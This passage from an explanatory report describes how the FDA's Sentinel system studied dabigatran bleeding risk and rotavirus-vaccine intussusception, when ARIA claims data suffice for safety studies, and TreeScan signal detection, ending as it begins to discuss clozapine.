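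The second study used Sentinel. The Pink Sheet's *Pradaxa Bleeding Risk Gets Deeper FDA Scrutiny In Mini-Sentinel Project* reports that the FDA posted the final draft of the study's protocol on December 30, 2013. Go, Singer and colleagues published the results in November 2017, in a paper reprinted in the National Academies' *Examining the Impact of Real-World Evidence on Medical Product Development* (2018). They matched 25,289 pairs of patients aged 21 or over from eight data partners, comparing patients only with others from the same partner.

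The table gives hazard ratios, which here mean much the same as rate ratios. A number below 1 favors dabigatran.

| Outcome | Medicare | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Digestive bleeding | 1.28 (1.14–1.44) | 1.04 (0.83–1.30) |
| Brain bleeding | 0.34 (0.26–0.46) | 0.51 (0.33–0.79) |
| Stroke caused by a clot | 0.80 (0.67–0.96) | 0.92 (0.65–1.28) |
| Heart attack | 0.92 (0.78–1.08) | 1.88 (1.22–2.90) |
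| Death | 0.86 (0.77–0.96) | Not measured |

The two studies agree better on digestive bleeding than the table suggests, because the Medicare patients were older. In Medicare, the risk was higher with dabigatran only for women aged 75 and over and men aged 85 and over. In Sentinel, the risk was 47% higher with dabigatran at ages 75 to 84 and 84% higher at 85 and over. Patients with reduced kidney function also had nearly twice the risk on dabigatran, though the confidence interval runs from 1.04 to 3.51. Medicare patients on the standard dose had a 51% higher risk than similar patients on warfarin, while those on the lower dose had no increase.

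The size of the increase is still uncertain. Hernandez and colleagues' *Risk of bleeding with dabigatran in atrial fibrillation* also used Medicare records. Its hazard ratio for digestive bleeding was 1.85, according to I.M. Matters' *Greater bleeding risk with dabigatran than warfarin in Medicare patients* (2014). Hernandez and colleagues found 58% more major bleeding overall with dabigatran than with warfarin, whereas the FDA's Medicare study found no difference (hazard ratio 0.97).

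**Brain bleeding.** Every study found less of it with dabigatran. Hernandez and colleagues' hazard ratio was 0.32, close to the FDA's Medicare result.

Medicare patients had 20% fewer strokes on dabigatran. The Sentinel study included only 135 strokes, compared with 475 in the Medicare study, and its confidence interval was wide enough to include both the same benefit and no benefit.

Sentinel's hazard ratio of 1.88 for heart attack looks alarming, but it depends on how the researchers did the analysis. When they allowed several warfarin users to be matched to each dabigatran user, the ratio fell to 1.13 and was no longer significant. Allowing a longer gap between prescriptions gave 1.43. RE-LY originally found more heart attacks with dabigatran, but the difference was no longer significant after the trial's researchers added events they had missed. Go and colleagues left the question open,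 which seems right given that the Medicare study had six times as many heart attacks and found no increase.

Only the Medicare study could measure deaths reliably, since it linked patients to Social Security records. The death rate was 14% lower with dabigatran. Fewer brain bleeds and strokes would explain some of the difference, but it could also have arisen in part if doctors tended to give dabigatran to patients who were healthier in ways the records did not show.

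A group of 1,000 Medicare patients taking dabigatran for a year would have about eight more major digestive bleeds and about six fewer brain bleeds than a similar group taking warfarin. The FDA still considered dabigatran's benefits greater than its risks and did not change the label.

### Why the first answer was partly wrong

Mini-Sentinel was right about brain bleeding, and the FDA's adjusted studies confirmed that dabigatran did not cause more major bleeding overall. Stimulated reporting is therefore still the best explanation for most of the surge in reports, although nobody measured what share of bleeds doctors reported for each drug. Mini-Sentinel's first count found less than half as much digestive bleeding with dabigatran as with warfarin, but the adjusted studies found about the same amount in younger patients and more in the oldest ones.

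The FDA suggested in 2014 that the Medicare result might differ from Mini-Sentinel's first count because the Medicare patients were older, and noted that the first count had not allowed rigorous adjustment. Neither explanation seems sufficient. Among patients aged 75 and over, Mini-Sentinel had found 2.5 digestive bleeds per 100,000 days on dabigatran and 4.7 on warfarin. Both later studies found the opposite pattern at those ages.

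The rates themselves suggest another problem. The table converts them all to bleeds per 1,000 person-years.

| | Digestive: dabigatran | Digestive: warfarin | Brain: dabigatran | Brain: warfarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Sentinel count | 5.7 | 12.8 | 2.8 | 8.7 |
| Medicare study | 34.2 | 26.5 | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| Sentinel study | 19.3 | 20.5 | 3.9 | 7.7 |

The dabigatran rate was more than three times as high in the Sentinel study as in the first count, and the warfarin rate was higher too. Matching kept more than 95% of the dabigatran users in both adjusted studies and dropped most of the warfarin users. If the first count had been wrong only because the warfarin patients were sicker, matching should have lowered the warfarin rate and left the dabigatran rate roughly unchanged.

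The rates of brain bleeding changed much less, so the first count probably missed many digestive bleeds, perhaps because its list of diagnosis codes was too narrow. To distort the comparison this much, it would also have had to miss a larger share of them among dabigatran users. Differences in the patients and years studied may explain some of the gap. Chance may have contributed, since the count included only 16 digestive bleeds on dabigatran, but is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

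### What a quick count can settle

The FDA published its first answer five months after sending the June query. The Medicare results took another 18 months, and the Sentinel study took five years. A simple comparison of bleeding rates was enough to make it very unlikely that dabigatran was causing several times as much bleeding as warfarin, which the raw reports seemed to suggest. Few kinds of confounding could have hidden a danger that large.

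The unadjusted count was not enough to rank dabigatran and warfarin on digestive bleeding. Its ratio of 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.74), taken at face value, suggested that dabigatran lowered the risk. The real difference in older patients was mostly smaller than a doubling, the range in which OMOP had found observational methods least reliable. About 209,000 more Americans received dabigatran between August 2012 and December 2013, and the count was falsely reassuring for the oldest of them, who were more likely to have digestive bleeding on dabigatran than on warfarin.

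An adjusted analysis does not have to take years. Sentinel later added propensity-score matching to its ready-made programs, and analysts ran one of them on these two drugs over the same period that Go and colleagues studied. The results were similar to theirs for every outcome except heart attack, where the hazard ratio was 1.24 instead of 1.88 and was not statistically significant.

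## Rotavirus vaccines: measuring a very rare harm across several insurers

Sentinel's study of rotavirus vaccines looked for *intussusception*, in which one part of the bowel folds into the next and blocks it. Doctors treat it with an enema of air or liquid, or with surgery, and untreated infants can die. The harm affects one or two infants in 100,000. That is much rarer than serious bleeding among people on blood thinners, which is common enough that the records of a few tens of thousands of patients can show a difference between two drugs.

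### RotaShield and its successors

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhea in young children. The first American vaccine against it, Wyeth's RotaShield, won approval in August 1998. By early July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* estimated that 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition by chance in the week after a dose, so the number of reports looked normal. But many cases never reach VAERS, so the reports understated a real danger, whereas reports on dabigatran had exaggerated the drug's danger. The timing was more suspicious, since 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose.

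The CDC also had records from Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, which had vaccinated 9,802 infants. Intussusception was 5.7 times as common in the week after a dose as in unvaccinated infants, but only one infant had fallen ill in that week, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. The CDC advised doctors to postpone further vaccinations while it gathered more data. Larger investigations later found one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants, according to the CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

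Two new vaccines followed, Merck's RotaTeq in 2006 and GlaxoSmithKline's Rotarix in 2008. Each had been tested in a trial of more than 60,000 infants, which is very large for a drug trial but still too small to detect a risk much lower than RotaShield's. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, explain that Merck expected only about eight cases among the first 60,000 infants, across the vaccine and placebo groups. With so few cases, Merck could aim only to show that RotaTeq did not raise the risk more than tenfold. The final relative risk was 1.6, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4.

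About 34,000 infants in that trial received the vaccine. A harm affecting 1 in 10,000 would have added three or four cases among them, but a harm affecting 1.5 in 100,000 would have added about half a case. Pooling the trials still leaves too few infants to detect a harm that rare. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2019) combined 25 trials and found no increase in risk, but a harm of that size would have added only one or two cases among the 104,647 vaccinated infants.

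### Three insurers and two designs

Studies in Australia and Mexico suggested a small increase in risk soon after the first dose of the new vaccines. In 2010, the FDA began its own study in the Post-Licensure Rapid Immunization Safety Monitoring program (PRISM), the vaccine part of the Mini-Sentinel pilot. Yih, Lieu and colleagues (2013) reported the results to the agency in *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants*, and the New England Journal of Medicine published a paper of the same title in February 2014.

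The records came from Aetna, Humana and HealthCore, which supplied data from the insurer WellPoint. They covered 2004 to 2011 and included 1,277,556 doses of RotaTeq, of which 507,874 were first doses. Rotarix was newer and much less common. The records included 103,098 doses of it, of which 53,638 were first doses.

The main analysis was self-controlled. It included only infants who developed intussusception within 42 days of a vaccination, and compared the number of cases in the first 7 or 21 days with those in days 22 to 42. This design controls for fixed traits such as sex and ethnicity. It also avoids counting vaccinated infants as unvaccinated because a record is missing.

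The second analysis, a cohort study, compared the rate of intussusception in the 21 days after a dose with the rate at all other times between 5 and 36 weeks of age, including in infants who never received the vaccine. Its estimates were more precise because it had 97 confirmed cases for comparison, while the self-controlled analysis of the first dose of RotaTeq had three. But vaccinated and unvaccinated infants may differ in ways that insurers do not record. Yih and colleagues trusted the self-controlled design more for deciding whether the vaccine caused any harm, and the cohort more for estimating the relative risk.

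### A background risk that changes with age

Self-controlled designs did well in OMOP's experiments, but they do not cancel out the effect of age. An infant's risk of intussusception changes quickly with age. Among American infants, the annual rate of hospitalization for it rises from 2 per 100,000 at birth to 12 at nine weeks and 62 at about six months, then falls to 26 by the first birthday.

Infants get their first dose at around two months, when the rate of intussusception is rising steeply with age. The comparison period begins three weeks later, when their risk would be higher even without the vaccine. If researchers ignored age, they would underestimate any harm from the vaccine, and a harmless vaccine would appear to protect infants.

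Adjusting for age has a large effect on the estimates for the first dose of RotaTeq. There were five confirmed cases in days 1 to 7 after that dose and three in days 22 to 42. Dividing 5/7 cases per day by 3/21 gives a relative risk of 5, which the adjustment raises to 9.1. In the cohort, it raises the relative risk from about 1.5 to 2.6. The third dose comes at around six months, when the background rate is near its peak and fairly flat, so the adjustment only changes the relative risk from 2.25 to 2.17.

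To make this correction in the self-controlled analysis, the team needed a reliable curve of risk by age. There were too few cases among its own unvaccinated infants to estimate one, so it used a published curve based on 3,463 cases in American hospital records from 11 years when no infants were receiving a rotavirus vaccine. A difference in overall rate between those hospitals and the three insurers would not affect the result, because a self-controlled analysis depends only on the shape of the curve.

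The team was wise to choose the curve before it calculated any risks, because the choice made some difference. The relative risk for the first week was 9.1 with the chosen curve and 7.0 with a rougher curve from the insurers' own data.

### From insurance codes to confirmed cases

The program searched for the diagnosis code for intussusception, a broader code for diseases of the appendix, and the procedure code for the enema that treats intussusception. It found 343 possible cases in hospitals and emergency departments, and the next step was to read the patients' charts.

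*Monitoring for Intussusception After Two Rotavirus Vaccines by the PRISM Program* (Yih, Lieu and colleagues, 2011), the study's protocol, describes how the investigators checked diagnoses against medical records without giving the FDA a list of sick children. The insurers ran a program that listed each infant's medical visits, and the investigators picked the visits most likely to settle the diagnosis. The insurers then added the names and addresses of the hospitals. A contractor copied the relevant pages of the records, blacked out the identifying details and sent the pages to the Operations Center. One insurer left in the city, state and ZIP code because a single state had produced a suspiciously large share of its cases.

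Pediatric specialists read the charts without knowing which infants had received a vaccine. A case counted as confirmed only if there was direct evidence from surgery, a scan, a diagnostic enema or an autopsy.

| Result of chart review | Possible cases |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 124 |
| Uncertain | 33 |
| Ruled out | 110 |
| No chart obtained | 76 |

Nobody could locate the doctor or hospital for half of the missing charts. In 26 cases the provider refused to take part, and in 12 it had no record of the patient.

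The reviewers confirmed only 46% of the cases whose charts they read. False cases make a real increase in risk look smaller, as in the earlier kidney failure example. If 46% of the cases in the comparison period are real and the vaccine has no effect on the false ones, a true relative risk of 2.6 looks like about 1.7. The relative risk fell by a similar amount, from 2.6 to 1.6, when the team added the cases without charts to the cohort analysis and treated them all as real. The result was no longer statistically significant.

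The self-controlled result for the first week was more robust. It fell from 9.1 to 5.7 with the same addition but remained significant. When the team also added the less certain cases and switched to the rougher age curve, it fell to 2.6, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 7.3. Yih and colleagues attribute this drop to misdiagnosed cases, and they are probably right, but it also shows how much the result depended on a handful of infants. Without the charts, the FDA could easily have concluded that RotaTeq carried no detectable risk.

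Chart review also corrected the vaccination records. Of the 124 infants with confirmed intussusception, 76 had evidence of vaccination, and for 14 that evidence appeared only in the charts. With claims alone, the cohort study could have counted some of those 14 as unvaccinated.

Doctors may look harder for intussusception in an infant who has just been vaccinated, and chart review cannot correct for that. This bias would resemble the stimulated reporting seen with dabigatran. The team calculated that it could explain the first-week result only if doctors had missed 8 of 11 cases in the comparison period. That seems unlikely, since intussusception blocks the bowel and 98% of the confirmed cases involved a hospital stay.

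### The excess risk and the new label

The main results for the first dose of RotaTeq were:

| Analysis | Days after vaccination | Cases | Relative risk (95% interval) | Extra cases per 100,000 first doses (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-controlled | 1–7 | 5 | 9.1 (2.2–39) | 1.1 (0.3–2.7) |
| Self-controlled | 1–21 | 8 | 4.2 (1.1–16) | 1.5 (0.2–3.2) |
| Cohort | 1–21 | 8 | 2.6 (1.2–5.8) | 1.2 (0.2–3.2) |

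A relative risk of 4.2 means that the vaccine caused about 76% of the eight cases, or 6.1 of them. The team had charts for only 78% of possible cases, so it divided 6.1 by 78% of the 507,874 first doses. This gave 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses, or one in about 65,000. The ninefold risk in the first week led to few extra cases because it applied for only seven days, at an age when intussusception is very rare.

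The three estimates of extra cases are close together, but the intervals extend from one case in about 500,000 infants to one in about 30,000. Yih (2014), in *Risk of Intussusception after Rotavirus Vaccination*, estimated the risk at about a tenth of RotaShield's. There was no significant increase after the second or third dose. A separate search for clusters, adjusted for testing 203 time windows, found that cases after the first dose clustered in days 3 to 7.

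The study provided much less evidence about Rotarix. Only one infant had confirmed intussusception in the six weeks after a first dose. The cohort analysis found a significant increase after the second dose, with 7.3 extra cases per 100,000, but this estimate was based on three cases and had an interval of 0.8 to 22. The self-controlled analysis found no significant increase after either dose.

The CDC ran a similar study at the same time in six health care organizations, and its conclusions seemed to be the opposite of Sentinel's. It found a significant risk of intussusception with Rotarix, which Contemporary Pediatrics' *Monovalent rotavirus vaccine elevates intussusception risk* gives as 5.3 per 100,000 infants who received both doses, and no significant risk with RotaTeq. But the two studies' counts were similar. In the week after a first dose of RotaTeq, Sentinel had five cases among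 508,000 infants and the CDC had four among 493,000. In the week after either dose of Rotarix, Sentinel had three cases in 103,000 doses and the CDC had six in about 200,000. *Rotavirus Vaccines*, an editorial by Glass and Parashar published with the two studies, called the differences marginal and concluded that both vaccines probably cause between one and five cases per 100,000 infants.

The FDA acted on the Sentinel results in June 2013, before the journal published them. The agency said it approved required changes to RotaTeq's prescribing and patient information, including the warnings section, to describe the increased risk after the first dose. It considered the Rotarix data inconclusive and did not use them to change that vaccine's label, which had carried a warning based on the Mexican data since September 2012.

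The CDC continued to recommend both vaccines and advised doctors to tell parents about the symptoms. Glass and Parashar cite an estimate that vaccinating the babies born in the United States in one year prevents about 53,000 hospital stays for diarrhea and causes between 45 and 213 cases of intussusception.

### Why one insurer was not enough

Yih and colleagues assumed in their protocol that 1.29 infants per 100,000 would have a recorded intussusception in the 21 days after a first dose even if the vaccine were harmless. An extra 1.5 cases per 100,000 would raise the rate to 2.79. The table shows the chance of detecting that increase with different numbers of first doses. It assumes a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and a background rate that is known exactly.

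| First doses | Expected cases, harmless vaccine | Expected cases, harmful vaccine | Cases needed to raise an alarm | Chance of detecting the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 4 | 31% |
| 200,000 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 6 | 48% |
| 500,000 | 6.5 | 14.0 | 12 | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.9 | 27.9 | 20 | 95% |

With 100,000 doses, the harmful vaccine would usually cause two or three cases, and a harmless one could easily be followed by as many by chance. The three insurers averaged 169,000 first doses of RotaTeq each, so an insurer working alone would probably have missed the harm. Even an earlier CDC study with 309,844 first doses found no significant increase, though its confidence interval could not exclude a risk of up to 1.5 per 100,000, which was Sentinel's main estimate.

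These percentages are optimistic for a self-controlled study, which has to estimate the comparison rate from its own few cases. When the team wrote the protocol, it wasn't sure Aetna would take part. It calculated that a self-controlled study with two insurers would have a 37% chance of detecting a doubling of risk after the first dose of RotaTeq, and that adding Aetna would raise this to 54%. For Rotarix, the chance was only 15% even with three insurers, so the inconclusive result was unsurprising.

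A single insurer could eventually collect enough records. The protocol lists the period of data each of the three companies had after RotaTeq's approval, and together these periods add up to about 11 years. One insurer of average size would have needed about that long to observe as many first doses. Meanwhile, doctors would have kept vaccinating infants without a warning about the risk on RotaTeq's label.

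## What Sentinel has and has not been able to answer

The dabigatran and rotavirus questions suited insurance records because a serious bleed or a blocked bowel usually puts the patient in the hospital, which then bills the insurer. Many other harms leave no such record. When the FDA considers whether ARIA, Sentinel's routine surveillance system, can assess a suspected risk of a new drug, it usually concludes that ARIA cannot.

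### Who has to do the study

The FDA often approves a drug while it is still unsure about a serious risk, and it can order the manufacturer to study that risk afterwards. Under section 505(o)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can order an observational study only if it finds that spontaneous reports and ARIA will not be enough. To order a clinical trial, it must also find that an observational study will not be enough.

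The FDA's decision about whether ARIA is sufficient is called the *sufficiency determination*. If ARIA is sufficient, the FDA has to do the study itself, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System*, which covers 2016 to 2021. If it is not, the agency writes a memo explaining why and often orders the company to do the study.

Manufacturers therefore gain when ARIA improves, and the assessment describes avoiding a required study as a key benefit for industry. Drug companies as a group help fund Sentinel through user fees, but the maker of a particular drug doesn't have to pay for the FDA's study of it. In return, the company gives up control to the FDA, which chooses the comparison drug, the diagnosis codes and the length of follow-up. Any of these choices can change the result.

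The agency has reasons to favor either finding. If the FDA finds ARIA insufficient, the work and the cost move to the company, but the FDA then depends on a study run by the firm with the most to lose from it. If the FDA finds ARIA sufficient, it gets an independent answer but has to use its own budget and staff. The public memos make it harder for the agency to choose whichever finding is more convenient.

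### How often ARIA was enough

The FDA counts *safety concerns*, each pairing a product with a possible harm, so a study of three blood thinners and severe uterine bleeding covers three concerns. From 2016 to 2024, the agency considered 579 concerns for ARIA and found the system insufficient for 333 of them, or 58%.

The success rate depends heavily on what one counts. The FDA's *Assessment in Support of the Sentinel System* (2022) examined only requests for an observational study by a manufacturer, and one request can cover several concerns.

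| What is counted | Years | ARIA sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for a company study | 2017–2021 | 11 of 145 (8%) |
| The same, without pregnancy questions | 2017–2021 | 11 of 53 (21%) |
| Safety concerns considered for a company study | 2016–2021 | 22 of 187 (12%) |
| All safety concerns | 2016–2024 | 246 of 579 (42%) |

The last row makes ARIA look more capable than the other rows do, because the FDA generally records an insufficient finding only when it is about to order a company study, which mostly happens at approval. Of the 134 insufficient findings that the Sentinel Operations Center reported for 2022 to 2024, 125 concerned drugs still under review. If an FDA scientist sees at once that claims data can't answer a question about an older drug, the count may never include the question.

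The row also includes work that did not measure a harm. Of the 133 concerns that ARIA took on between 2016 and 2021, 43 had no particular health outcome, and some of these were only about who was using a drug.

Even when the FDA finds ARIA sufficient, an answer may take many years. By the end of 2024, the agency had found ARIA sufficient for 26 serious risks of 11 drugs that might otherwise have required company studies. It had finished with 16 of these risks, eight of which belonged to a single product, an alcohol injection that doctors use to destroy excess heart muscle. The other ten were still in progress, including risks of three psoriasis drugs that the FDA had approved in 2017 and early 2018. For most of the drugs with planned studies, the agency was still tracking sales and waiting for enough people to have taken them.

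### Bills without test results

Brodalumab, one of those psoriasis drugs, illustrates the limits of claims data. The Sentinel Initiative's *Assessing ARIA's Ability to Evaluate a Safety Concern*, the public list of sufficiency memos, lists nine outcomes for the drug. ARIA was sufficient for three: serious infection, heart attack and stroke, and neutropenia (a shortage of infection-fighting white blood cells) that leads to a hospital stay. It was not sufficient for others, including neutropenia outside the hospital, fatal cardiac events, cancer and suicidal thoughts.

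The likely reasons are gaps in insurers' data. An insurer pays for a blood test but often does not receive the result, so its records may miss a low cell count in a patient who isn't hospitalized. A fatal heart attack at home may produce no bill. Cancer can take longer to appear than most people stay with one insurer. A patient's suicidal thoughts may appear only in a doctor's notes.

The Operations Center's two assessments list the causes of insufficiency. One concern can have several causes, and the later figures leave out pregnancy questions.

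| Cause | 2016–2021 | 2022–2024, without pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| No test results, vital signs or similar clinical data | 89 | 60 |
| ARIA's programs could not do the analysis | 82 | 1 |
| Information only in free text, such as doctors' notes | 73 | 25 |
| Nobody had checked the diagnosis codes against charts | 72 | 25 |
| No adequate codes for the condition | 60 | 43 |
| Too few patients | 57 | 3 |
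| Needed a link to another data source | 52 | 21 |
| Patients not followed for long enough | 44 | 25 |

The second cause nearly disappeared mostly because the pregnancy questions were removed. More money could fix some of the other causes. Researchers can test a set of codes by comparing it with medical charts, as the rotavirus team did. Tests like this for serious infections and lymphoma made six of the first 22 ARIA studies possible. But about half of the later concerns that lacked adequate or tested codes for the outcome also had another problem, so testing the codes would not have been enough.

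The FDA also sets a high standard for identifying cases. A tested set of codes exists for progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare and often fatal brain infection, and 90% of the patients it identifies have the disease. The agency still found ARIA insufficient for eight concerns about this infection. It wanted either a review of medical charts or codes tested in people with multiple sclerosis, the patients taking the drugs in question.

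Sentinel sometimes has too few patients to answer a question. When the FDA approved dabigatran for children in June 2021, it did not find ARIA sufficient to study major bleeding, which Sentinel had already measured in adults. The likely reason is that too few children take the drug.

**Pregnancy.** In the FDA's count, 92 of the 145 requests were about pregnancy, and ARIA was insufficient for all 92. Trials usually exclude pregnant women, so at approval the agency often knows little about the risk to a fetus. It therefore wants to check for any harm to mother or child, but ARIA's standard programs can only look for harms specified in advance.

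A policy change also increased the number of these failures. Companies had long set up registries of pregnant women who take a drug, but these often enrolled too few women. In 2019 draft guidance, the FDA introduced a second study, usually in a health database, to go with each registry. Every such study needs a sufficiency determination. On the public list, 13 of the 19 entries dated 2024 include a question about pregnancy or fetal growth.

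ARIA can help when the FDA suspects a specific harm. In 2019, data from a registry suggested that modafinil and armodafinil, two drugs for excessive sleepiness, might cause heart defects in babies. The registry was small, and its comparison group came from a birth defects program in Atlanta, where the mothers may have differed in many ways. The FDA used ARIA to look for heart defects in 2019 and 2020 and for other birth defects in 2022, and found no association with either. The agency has until September 30, 2027 to settle on a standard process for deciding which pregnancy studies a drug needs.

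### What followed from the completed studies

The FDA had disclosed 119 ARIA drug studies from these years and reported 87 of them as complete. The most common result, in 27 studies, was reassurance that the agency did not need to act. Ten contributed to a change in a drug's label, and seven supported monitoring for new safety problems.

Some of the label changes followed a clear finding of harm. The FDA compared people taking hydrochlorothiazide, a common blood pressure drug, with people taking ACE inhibitors. The hydrochlorothiazide group had more skin cancer, mainly squamous cell carcinoma and mainly in white patients who had taken large amounts over time. The agency added the risk to the label. In other cases Sentinel only described how doctors used a drug, and the evidence of harm came from elsewhere.

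**Ustekinumab and serious infection.** Ustekinumab (Stelara) suppresses part of the immune system, so it could plausibly increase the risk of infection. When the FDA approved it for Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, in September 2016, it found ARIA sufficient to study serious infections and did not order the manufacturer to study them. Serious infections are well suited to study in claims data because they often lead to hospital treatment, and Sentinel's researchers had tested codes for identifying them.

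The FDA completed its study of infections in Crohn's disease patients taking ustekinumab about seven years after approving the drug for that disease. It concluded that the label already described the risk adequately and took no action. The FDA approved ustekinumab for ulcerative colitis, a related disease, in October 2019, and the matching study of infections was still in progress at the end of 2024. ARIA was not sufficient to study cancer in the same patients.

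**Beta-blockers and low blood sugar.** This question began with a published case report of severe low blood sugar in a baby taking nadolol, a beta-blocker, for a hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels. The FDA has approved some beta-blockers for particular uses in children, including one for hemangiomas, but doctors also prescribe others without specific approval. Nobody knew how many children were taking them.

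The FDA used Sentinel to count the children taking beta-blockers, find out why they took them and measure how often their records showed low blood sugar. After considering these results along with spontaneous reports, published cases and poison center records, it approved a warning for all beta-blockers about low blood sugar in children and in people who cannot describe their symptoms.

Sentinel supplied the denominator that spontaneous reports lack, but it did not raise the first suspicion, and a rate among users alone can't show that the drug caused the episodes. The recorded rate is probably too low, because mild episodes of low blood sugar that parents correct with a feed never appear in the claims.

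### Searching for harms nobody suspected

Every study described so far began with a suspected harm. Congress also wanted the FDA to find harms that nobody had suspected, which means testing a drug against a very large number of diagnoses. If each of 1,000 independent tests has a 5% false alarm rate, a harmless drug would produce about 50 false alarms.

Sentinel uses a free program called TreeScan, which arranges diagnoses in a hierarchy, from individual diagnoses to groups of related ones to whole organ systems. The program tests every level because a drug might cause one specific disease or slightly raise the risk of several related ones.

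Suppose researchers match equal numbers of people starting a new drug and an older one, and count later liver diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | New drug | Older drug | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaundice | 16 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Toxic hepatitis | 18 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Liver failure | 20 | 8 | 2.7 |
| All three together | 54 | 20 | 8.1 |

If the drugs are equally safe, each event is as likely to occur in one group as in the other. The score measures how badly the counts fit that assumption:

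Score = a × ln(a / e) + b × ln(b / e)

Here a and b are the numbers of events on the new and older drugs, and e is half of their total. For the whole branch, e is 37 and the score is 54 × ln(54/37) + 20 × ln(20/37), or 8.1. The program tests only for excesses on the new drug, so it gives a branch no score if the older drug has more events.

To correct for the number of tests, the program simulates a harmless drug thousands of times. In each simulation, it assigns every event in the tree to one of the two groups by the equivalent of a coin toss, recalculates all the scores and keeps only the highest. A real score counts as an alert only if it exceeds at least 95% of these highest scores, so if the comparison is unbiased, a harmless drug has only a 5% chance of producing any alert.

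With 1,000 independent diagnoses, the threshold would be about 7.5. The liver branch would pass it, but none of the three diagnoses would come close on its own. In a real tree, the branches overlap, so the tests are not independent. The simulations allow for this automatically, whereas dividing 5% by the number of tests would be too strict.

The correction makes real harms harder to detect. A study of one suspected harm needs about 55 events across the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk, while a scan of 1,000 independent diagnoses needs about 200.

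It also does not correct for bias, as the FDA's three pilot scans in 2022 showed. The scan of semaglutide produced alerts for nausea, diarrhea and constipation, which are known side effects, but also for obesity and sleep apnea. Semaglutide does not cause obesity, but doctors prescribe it to people who have diabetes or want to lose weight, and those people are more likely to have obesity and sleep apnea. Similarly, the scan of erenumab, a migraine drug, produced an alert for headache.

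Another erenumab alert, for diseases of the brain's blood vessels, looked more serious. FDA staff read the medical histories of the patients included in the alert, which were reconstructed from claims with names removed, and found little reason to suspect the drug. The third pilot examined a version of filgrastim, which raises white blood cell counts, and found mainly muscle and bone symptoms.

The FDA then made the scans routine for widely used new drugs. It had required at least 25,000 new users for the pilots, and the scans did not cover cancer or pregnancy outcomes. It has since scanned five more products, including the eczema drug dupilumab and the flu drug baloxavir. By the end of 2024, two scans had produced alerts that the agency judged worth reviewing formally. It closed both reviews at the first stage, before a full evaluation.

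The scans have not yet found a new harm. They can detect common side effects, since they found the known ones. But the FDA chose popular drugs that had already gone through trials, which should have revealed most common harms. A rare harm would have to pass the stricter threshold. The lack of discoveries is therefore only modest evidence that these drugs have no undiscovered harms.

### The criticism of Sentinel's results

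Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg predicted this difficulty in *Electronic Health Data for Postmarket Surveillance* (Drug Safety, 2015). Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, quotes their conclusion that there was "no credible evidence" that electronic health data could reliably reveal new drug risks. They argued that researchers had struggled even to confirm known harms, and that results varied so much with the data and study design that researchers could reach a wrong answer by accident or deliberately produce the one they wanted.

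OMOP's experiments support much of this. The two critics wrote before the full Sentinel System launched and before the FDA began its routine scans, but no scan result so far contradicts them. But their definition of success is narrow. A system that measures a suspected harm can be useful even if the suspicion came from somewhere else, as Sentinel was with the rotavirus vaccine.

The FDA judges Sentinel mainly by this second kind of work. Its 2022 assessment credited the system with 82 studies and more than 40 regulatory actions in five years, but listed the search for unknown harms as unfinished. The Sentinel Initiative (2024) reported that ARIA had evaluated 170 safety concerns by the end of 2023, and that 75 assessments had contributed to regulatory outcomes. The FDA counts a decision to do nothing as an outcome, and it was the most common one. Such reassurance has value if the study could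 have detected the harm, but a count of outcomes doesn't show whether it could.

Outsiders find it hard to check the record. The FDA has no central public database of safety concerns, its information about many studies is incomplete, and its documents use terms inconsistently. The agency redacted 31 of the 579 concerns, as well as 23 studies in addition to the 119 it disclosed. One entry from 2023 names the product, hormonal contraceptives, but hides the suspected harm. The main total is also slightly uncertain. The two assessments report 197 and 134 insufficient findings, or 331 together, while a count of the public record in September 2025 gives 333.

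The FDA has some reason to keep a study secret while it is under way, because news of an unproven danger could frighten patients into stopping a drug and prompt a surge of reports. But from 2022 to 2024, Sentinel posted 39 packages of code and the results of 221 analyses, and its researchers published 51 papers. It is easier to examine one finished study in detail than to find out what happened to all the questions the FDA has asked.

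### Linking bills to clinical records

In both assessments, Sentinel was most often insufficient because its data lacked clinical detail. The FDA has been working to fix this since 2019. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Improving the Surveillance of Medical Product Safety* (2024), the agency asked the Innovation Center, which the hospital's researchers lead, to build a new data source from electronic health records. The result, the Real-World Evidence Data Enterprise, links each patient's health record to their insurance claims, so that each can fill gaps in the other.

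Two companies, TriNetX and HealthVerity, supply the network with linked records on more than 21 million people. Four academic institutions and health systems supply records on another 4.5 million, with much freer access to doctors' notes. The network exceeds its original target of ten million people, but it is only about a fifteenth of the size of Sentinel's claims database, so it will be of limited use for very rare harms.

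Researchers can also use the smaller network to correct a study in the larger one. Suppose the linked records show that 30% of people on a new drug smoke, compared with 20% on an older drug, and that smoking triples the risk of the harm. Smoking alone would make the new drug look 14% more dangerous. Claims data don't show who smokes, but researchers can allow for a distortion of that size if the linked patients resemble the rest.

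The network's best-documented contribution to a regulatory decision concerns clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia that has not responded to other treatments. Clozapine can cause severe neutropenia, so since 2015 the FDA had required regular blood counts and documentation of the results under a safety program. In September 2023, the agency began to reconsider whether it still needed the program.

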